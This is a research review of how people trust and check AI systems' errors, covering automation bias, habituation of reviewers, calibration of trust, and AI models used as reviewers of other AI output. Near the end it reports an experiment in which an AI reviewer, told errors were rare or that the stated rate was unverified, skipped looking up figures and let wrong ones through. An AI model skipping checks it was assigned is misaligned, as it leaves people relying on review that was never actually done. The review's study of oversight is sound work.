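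The number of absurd AI errors that people share depends on how many people use a system as well as on its error rate. If a million people make 20 requests each and 2% fail, there are 400,000 failures. If one failure in 10,000 is absurd enough to share, people will have 40 examples to share. If the error rate then halves but the number of users triples, they will have 60.

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a few vivid examples can strongly affect their estimates. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) suggest in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* that this habit, called the availability heuristic, may explain why people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

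### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied how people react to algorithms' mistakes well before chatbots. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. Other researchers found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

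People's willingness to follow an algorithm's advice seems to depend on the kind of decision. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang cite research in which people discounted algorithms' advice on tasks they considered subjective. In another study they cite, about 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions and 51% for more serious ones. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that human projection could produce both patterns, since it can make people either too optimistic or too pessimistic about an AI. Much of the older evidence comes from tools that made simple recommendations, so it may not apply to systems that write text or draw diagrams.

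### Whether errors on easy tasks cost more trust

If people expect an AI to find the same things hard as they do, errors on easy tasks should damage trust most. Papenmeier and colleagues tested this with made-up classifiers that labelled sentences from shopping requests as describing a jacket or a laptop. A sentence about pockets and a hood is easy to label, while one about wanting something new and cheap could describe either product. Each participant saw 30 labelled sentences and judged whether each label was right, without being told the answers. Three of the classifiers made eight mistakes each, on different kinds of sentence, so all three were 73% accurate. Each row of the table shows results from 45 people.

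| Where the mistakes fell | Actual accuracy | Labels participants agreed with | Accuracy participants estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Sentences impossible to classify | 73% | 86% | 78% |

The estimates rise with the share of labels that participants agreed with. Participants spotted nearly all the mistakes on easy sentences but often accepted a label when they were in doubt. The experiment therefore shows that people notice errors on easy sentences more often, but not that they judge those errors more harshly than the errors they notice on hard sentences.

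In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis and colleagues made both kinds of error easy to see and measured reliance with real money. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork or a loop. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed, then saw the resulting diagram. At the end, they saw a summary that included the error rate.

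Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves. Each success earned them $0.50. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. A bid determines whether someone buys but not what they pay, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what using the tool is worth to them. For someone who expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time, that is 0.9 × $0.50, or $0.45.

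| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of a try at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. They may have bid low overall because they disliked risk or doubted their own prompts. But their bids fell by only 22% between the top and bottom rows, while the tool's success rate fell by 44%. Some caution is reasonable after only ten examples.

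Whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams made little difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People bid $0.23 on average after seeing errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard ones. The difference, about one cent before rounding, was not statistically significant, and it was no larger among people who had seen several errors.

This result is compatible with a small effect. Dreyfuss and Raux found that failure on an easy mathematics problem lowered people's predictions by about five percentage points more than failure on a hard one. With a reward of $0.50, five points are worth 2.5 cents, and the bidding experiment was not precise enough to rule out a difference of that size. The average bid could also stay the same even if people had learned something, because someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and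 more for complex ones.

Participants also rated how useful they expected AI to be, before and after seeing the errors, and errors on easy tasks did lower these ratings slightly more than errors on hard tasks. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks also bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The parenting chatbot experiment described earlier also found that stranger mistakes reduced people's use of a system.

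### Patterns that are unexpected but clear

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing alignment, or how well a system's pattern of success matches what users expect, from clarity, or how sure users are of what the system can do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. Users need fewer examples to learn a system's limits when it fails where they expect, but they can also learn an unexpected pattern if it is obvious or if they have enough experience.

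In the diagram experiment, both patterns were easy to spot because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, from simplest to most complex or the reverse, which grouped the errors at one end. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the errors are random or depend on an inconspicuous feature, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect an unclear error pattern to reduce reliance more than one that doesn't match users' expectations. If they are right, the jagged frontier puts users off mainly when they can't tell which tasks the AI will get wrong. The experiment did not vary how clear the pattern was, so this explanation remains untested.

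### Trust carried from one task to the next

A chatbot's limits are harder to learn because it has many uses. As the previous section described, Biswas and colleagues found that people carried beliefs about a simulated AI from one task to the next and revised them at about half the ideal speed. The AI's accuracy varied widely, from 30% on grammar questions to 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every round.

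Once the researchers accounted for how accurate participants believed the AI had been on one task, its actual accuracy on that task had no further effect on participants' starting estimates for the next. Two people who saw the same results but drew different conclusions therefore began the next task with different expectations.

When participants estimated the AI's accuracy ten points higher, the odds that they would let it answer rose by a little under 20%. The link was strongest for grammar and weakest for pictures, where people already relied on the AI heavily. Participants who were more confident in their own ability let the AI answer less often.

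People who generally trusted automation more also gave higher estimates before they had seen the AI do anything, by about eight points for each additional point on a five-point trust scale. Such differences could persist for a long time outside the laboratory, where users rarely see the correct answer after every request.

### When a better model lowers joint output

Misplaced trust also affects how carefully people check an AI's work. Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of a worker who uses an AI on a series of identical projects. The worker spends a fixed time t₀ setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends a further time t reviewing the result. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the AI's scale, measured on a logarithmic scale, and α describes how well scale translates into success on this kind of work. If the AI fails, the worker fixes the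 mistake with probability 1 − e^(−t). The project as a whole therefore succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−αs − t).

A worker with C hours can complete C/(t + t₀) projects, so the expected number of successes is

R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C/(t + t₀).

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best review time, t, satisfies t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs + t). As the AI improves, that time falls, reaching zero when the AI's success rate without review is t₀/(1 + t₀).

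The worker knows the AI's scale but may misjudge α. The table applies the formulas to a worker with 100 hours and a set-up time of one hour, and compares accurate estimates of α with estimates that are too high or too low by a factor of three.

| AI's success rate alone | Successes with accurate beliefs | With α overestimated | With α underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
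| 10% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 22.6 | 35.2 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.3 |
| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |

When the AI succeeds 20% of the time, the overconfident worker believes it succeeds 49% of the time. The worker spends about three minutes reviewing each project, when 49 minutes would be best, and ends up with fewer successes than someone working without AI. Qi and Wang call this drop the scaling paradox. Correcting the worker's belief would raise output from 22.6 to 35.6, while improving the AI's success rate from 20% to 30% would raise it only to 30.0. A worker who underestimates the AI always benefits when the AI improves, though less than a worker with accurate beliefs.

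The paradox depends on several assumptions:

- The overestimate has to exceed a certain threshold, which depends on the set-up time. Small errors of judgment do not reverse the benefit of a better AI.
- The worker misjudges α by the same factor however much the AI improves, and does not learn from failed projects.
- Nobody can tell whether the AI's output is right without spending time on it.
- A failed project earns nothing but does no further harm. If failures caused damage, overconfidence would cost more than the table shows.

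The paradox also disappears once the AI is good enough to need no review. That threshold is a success rate of 50% when set-up takes one hour and 90% when it takes nine. So the problem can affect even quite accurate systems if each project takes a long time to set up.

Qi and Wang argue that people continue to misjudge AI because its performance varies between tasks and new models arrive every few months. They cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. That trial supports the assumption that people can keep overestimating AI after using it. No experiment has yet confirmed the formula's prediction that joint output can fall as a model improves.

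### Whether trust has followed accuracy

Surveys that repeat the same question show no single trend. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), AP-NORC asked roughly 1,000 American adults how confident they were that information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable and factual. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how often people can trust information generated by AI. In *Survey*, Rowe (2025) compares the 2024 and 2025 results on the accuracy of AI tools from the programming website Stack Overflow's annual survey of software developers.

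| Survey | Measure of trust | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | At least somewhat confident | 38% in 2023, 35% in 2024, 50% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University | Trust it most or almost all of the time | 22% in April 2025, 21% in March 2026 |
| Stack Overflow | Trust the accuracy of AI tools | 43% in 2024, 33% in 2025 |

AI systems became much more accurate over these years, so trust has followed accuracy only loosely, if at all. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac surveys are compatible, because most of the increase that AP-NORC found was among people who are only "somewhat" confident. The share who were very or extremely confident rose only from 5% to 9%. Quinnipiac's measure would not detect a change from no confidence to a little.

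In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 49% of adults said they could trust AI's information only some of the time. That is a sensible answer for someone who makes many requests that AI handles badly, or who cannot tell which answers are wrong. Only 20% of AP-NORC's respondents found it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, while 42% found it difficult.

Developers' trust in AI tools fell while use grew. The share using the tools or planning to use them rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of developers actively distrusted the tools' accuracy and that their main complaint was output that is almost right. The article also quotes a different pair of figures for trust, 40% and 29%, but the fall is about the same size. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents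 choose to take part, so they may not represent all developers.

Newcomers could lower average trust among users even if nobody changed their mind. But if the trust figures covered only people who used or planned to use AI, the share who trusted it would have fallen only from 43% to about 39%, even if every newcomer distrusted it.

Developers may also have begun giving AI harder work. Suppose a tool's failure rate on short pieces of code falls from 10% to 2%, and a developer responds by also giving it larger jobs, on which it fails 20% of the time. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the developer sees an overall failure rate of 11%, slightly higher than before. Testing this explanation would require records of developers' requests, which the survey does not collect.

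People who use AI more also trust it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 80% of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives trusted its information some or a lot, compared with 20% of those who had never used it. Good experiences may build trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it. NORC asked about trust only once, in November 2025, so its data can't separate these explanations.

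Use of AI can grow even when trust in it does not. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in under a year, while trust stayed flat. People may also use AI for tasks where they say they would not. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people said they would like to do tasks with how they did them. On 8 of 12 easy tasks, they used AI significantly more often than they had predicted. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did.

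## Whether people catch the wrong answers

People who don't fully trust an AI system can still use it safely if they catch its mistakes before acting on them. Review is a second filter, because an error gets through only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it. The rate of undetected errors is therefore

U = q × (1 − d),

where q is the AI's error rate and d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches.

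Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Undetected errors then make up 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of all answers. A newer system is wrong only 5% of the time, but its reviewer has become less careful and catches only 30% of the errors, so undetected errors make up 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% of all answers. The AI makes a quarter as many errors, yet the user is hardly better off. If the reviewer had stayed as careful as before, only 1% of answers would have been undetected errors.

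Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. If the reviewer does this to 2% of the newer system's right answers, it adds 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9 percentage points to the final error rate, more than half as much as the errors the reviewer misses.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answer from its explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 short trivia questions. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw one model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how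 sure they sounded.

The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true".

They compared people's confidence with the models' on two measures. Calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

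ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence − share correct|,

where n is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, that band's difference is 0.30. They measured discrimination by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones.

The calibration gap is how much higher people's calibration error is than the model's. The discrimination gap is how much lower people's AUROC is than the model's.

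| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
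| Discrimination: people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models, so the models' internal numbers were much more informative about likely errors than their explanations were. The calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini.

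Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so more of them were hard than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% in a larger sample of trivia. Even someone who had a good idea of its usual accuracy would have overestimated its score on these questions. But PaLM 2 did about as well on the chosen questions as on the full set, and people overestimated it too. The selection also doesn't explain why people were so poor at picking out the wrong answers.

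Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People trusted long explanations (a median of 115 words with GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Discrimination between right and wrong answers averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which was no real difference.

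People trusted answers that began "I am not sure" least, those that began "I am somewhat sure" more, and those that began "I am sure" most. To estimate what would happen if the wording always reflected the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the two matched. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. In this subset, the gaps narrowed for all three models.

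The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used to measure the improvement, which makes it look larger than it would be in practice. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for discrimination, both still better than with default explanations.

Judging the model's answers better did not help participants answer more questions correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they picked the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy either. Most participants were not experts, so they could learn that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can look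 the answer up or ask a specialist.

### Fluency, citations and displayed reasoning

Length is one of several features that can make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several anonymous chatbots over three rounds. They often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluent language, clear structure and plausible citations, and accepted well-written wrong answers. The rating forms also changed between rounds, so the denser tasks may not fully explain the shift.

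Citations help readers catch errors only if they open them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to check it against its source. Many of those searches may not have been important enough to check. People also miss errors when they look for them. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026), 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 errors planted in AI-assisted writing, which included invented citations, logical fallacies and evidence that didn't support the conclusion. The best of the four groups caught 61%.

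Many models now display some of their reasoning before they answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this text resembles human deliberation and so encourages people to treat the model as an authority. The text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and users often see only a summary or a label such as "evaluating". Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how displayed reasoning affects the errors people catch. Someone who can follow a derivation may find a mistake in it that they would miss if they saw only the answer.

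The evidence from medicine is also mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently stop clinicians from accepting wrong recommendations and sometimes increase their trust in them. It also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Labelling a judgment as the work of an AI can make people less likely to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate grade and told them that either an AI or a person had assigned it. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the more than 1,300 teachers, all in Greece, were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought it came from an AI. Younger teachers,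 those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge it.

### Whether attention falls as errors become rarer

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport security screeners, and that obvious remedies often fail. Making people wait before they answer does not eliminate it, and neither does showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Detection also gets worse the longer people keep watch, according to the summary of vigilance research in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

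Becker and colleagues found one remedy that worked. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 displays, many or all containing a T, and gave feedback on them. Further experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that looked like the ones in those displays. Airports do something similar when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

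An organization could likewise plant known errors among an AI's answers to keep its reviewers alert, but the planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Searching for a letter is also very different from checking a legal summary. A direct test would vary how often a language model makes errors and count how many people miss, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

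Trials in medicine show that professionals miss AI errors even when the errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

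| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. Since 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, people can't have missed the wrong ones mainly because they were rare.

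Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points.

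People may be even worse at catching errors in daily work, where errors are rarer than in these trials. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that its own design, which included unusually many cancers, could have made readers more vigilant and inflated the rate at which they corrected errors.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents for public projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the AI's proposed changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

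Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the year, and the study did not measure how many defects the code contained. It therefore shows that reviewers objected less often, but does not establish that they missed more errors.

Interviews suggest that some people check less as they gain confidence. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked important work closely and chose to let minor tasks pass. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and skipping review when they were short of time. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude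 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more often both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent. Some users may therefore be shifting their attention from routine approvals to moments when something looks wrong.

### When it makes sense to check less

Checking less can be a reasonable response to a better system. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI's draft for V minutes. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, so the worker misses it with probability e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error takes R minutes, and an error that gets through costs c minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if it saves more than a minute on average. To minimize total time, the worker should stop when

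q × e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R).

The left side is the rate of undetected errors, and the right side does not depend on the AI's accuracy. The table uses Lijo's example, in which κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes. In the last column, the worker believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it actually does.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Undetected errors | Undetected errors with too much trust |
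|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% | 5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% | 2% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the well-informed worker saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but the rate of undetected errors stays the same. The finished work becomes more accurate only once the AI is good enough to need no checking. A worker who catches a smaller share of errors as the AI improves is therefore not necessarily careless. This exact result assumes that each minute of checking is equally likely to reveal an error that is still there. Under other assumptions, the rate of undetected errors changes somewhat as the AI improves.

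A worker who trusts the AI too much works faster but misses more errors. When the AI errs 20% of the time, a worker who believes it errs only 2% of the time loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the later consequences. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to be too suspicious.

The management consultants in Dell'Acqua's study showed a similar pattern on the task that AI handled badly. Lijo notes that those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those who used GPT-4 without extra guidance took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. The GPT-4 users may have trusted it too much, but may also have checked little because a mistake in an experiment has few consequences.

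Employers face the same trade-off when they pay people to review AI output. If each check takes two minutes, a reviewer who catches every error spends 10 minutes per error when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 400 minutes when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that the cost of motivating people to stay vigilant rises as errors become rarer. An organization might rationally choose a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged.

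### When review works

Review works best when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. In the second human study by Zhou and colleagues, people rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and many anagrams. Under Lijo's formula, if the AI errs 5% of the time, cutting the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1 reduces the best checking time from 8.9 to 3.4 minutes and undetected errors from 0.85% to 0.17%. Lowering the AI's error rate from 5% to 2% instead would save about as much checking time but leave undetected errors unchanged. Direct links to the relevant passage in a source, or lists of what an AI changed in a document, could therefore help more than a modest gain in accuracy.

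Programmers can check code easily by running automated tests, but passing them shows only that the code does what the tests cover. "From Delegation to Action Approval" describes research in which developers found unfamiliar AI-written code hard to review and sometimes accepted passing tests as evidence that it was correct. It also cites a study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to think their code was secure.

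Warnings can also help people notice that a system makes mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants told that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. However, noticing some errors is much easier than catching them all, and the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly.

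### Choosing which answers to review

Few organizations can check every answer, so many send only some cases to a person. If the reviewed cases contain a share s of all the errors, the rate of undetected errors is

U = q × (1 − s × d).

Choosing cases at random makes s equal to the share of cases reviewed. A better rule finds more errors for the same effort.

Checking the cases that people find hard catches more errors than checking a random sample only if the AI also fails more often on those cases. In the Dutch word puzzles described earlier, the fifth that people found hardest contained about half of the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol made with maximum reasoning. A reviewer who checked only those puzzles and caught 80% of the errors in them would remove about 40% of the total. In the TIMSS mathematics problems, the 2023 version of ChatGPT failed about equally often at every level of difficulty,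 so the hardest fifth would contain about a fifth of the errors. The same reviewer would remove about 16% of the total, the same as by checking a random fifth. If an AI does worse on the cases people find easy, checking the hard ones would catch fewer errors than checking a random sample of the same size.

The rule can also hide its own failure, because if nobody checks the "easy" cases, the review records will show errors only in the hard ones. Checking a random sample of the easy cases as well would reveal the missed errors.

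An AI can help choose which cases to review, but people who review only those cases also miss the errors the AI missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates review of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review raised that to 25, because it also found errors in cases the AI had not flagged. When the AI flagged all the detectable errors, 21 jurisdictions reached the target without ordinary review and 27 with it. These results come from assumed detection rates, not from a trial with real reviewers.

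Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the other on 29.6%. A company that pays for reviewers' time could easily care more about that difference than about the difference in accuracy.

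### What a second AI reviewer adds

A second AI can check every answer without getting bored, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models judge whether the same claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

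p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies the formula to models with error rates of 10% and 5%. The last column gives the share of the better model's errors that a disagreement would expose.

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

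A second opinion can thus expose nearly all of the better model's errors or none of them, with both models' accuracy unchanged. The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 open models. They read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families.

In practice, choosing a reviewer from another family made little difference. With one method of reading the activations, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than the modest fall in correlation.

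Adding more AI reviewers also helps less than it would if their judgments were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Even reviewers with different designs can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with AI systems built specifically for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such system. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* points out that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they become harder for people to see, which is when people are likely to depend most on AI reviewers.

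Some errors that models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradiction exposes those 6 errors, but the other 4 look the same as agreement on a true claim. The method therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, and it finds few in models that are wrong without contradicting themselves.

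A reviewer also has to accept correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revise its answer whenever a reviewer rejected it.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
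| The same model | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta | 2 | 0 | 52 |

Only the improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but its lead over self-review was not significant, so the experiment does not prove that a reviewer from another company is better. Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, changed no answers.

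The best reviewer also depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person checked every rejected answer, they would check 59 answers and find 41 errors with the Gemini model reviewing its own work, or check 28 and find 27 with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer. Self-review would be better if missed errors had serious consequences, and gpt-oss-20b would be better if the person had little time for checking.

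AI reviewers are much better at finding some kinds of error than others. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model that reviewed work in a fresh session caught 48% of factual errors but only 13% of contextual ones.

AI reviewers can also skip checks when they expect few errors. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up, and told it to count each look-up as 3 minutes and each undetected error as 10 hours. When Lijo told it correctly that 30% of the drafts contained an error, no wrong figures got through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Even when it was instructed to treat the stated rate as unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

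An AI reviewer can also direct a person's attention instead of making the final decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. As in the 2025 trial, the physicians diagnosed six cases, and the AI's recommendations contained planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light rating based on the average of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw the benchmark accuracy and the ratings together, the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the ratings.

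## Measuring reliability for a stated use

To decide how carefully to check an AI system's work, users need to know how often it fails in their particular use. Benchmarks rarely show this, partly because their designers often pick questions that models get wrong. Engineers have long used a different kind of test to estimate the failure rates of ordinary software, and researchers are now adapting it to language models.

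### Finding failures and counting them

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for failures so developers can fix their causes, and it favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often a system will fail in its intended use, so its cases have to resemble that use. Similarly, a driving instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner watches the learner drive in conditions meant to resemble everyday traffic.

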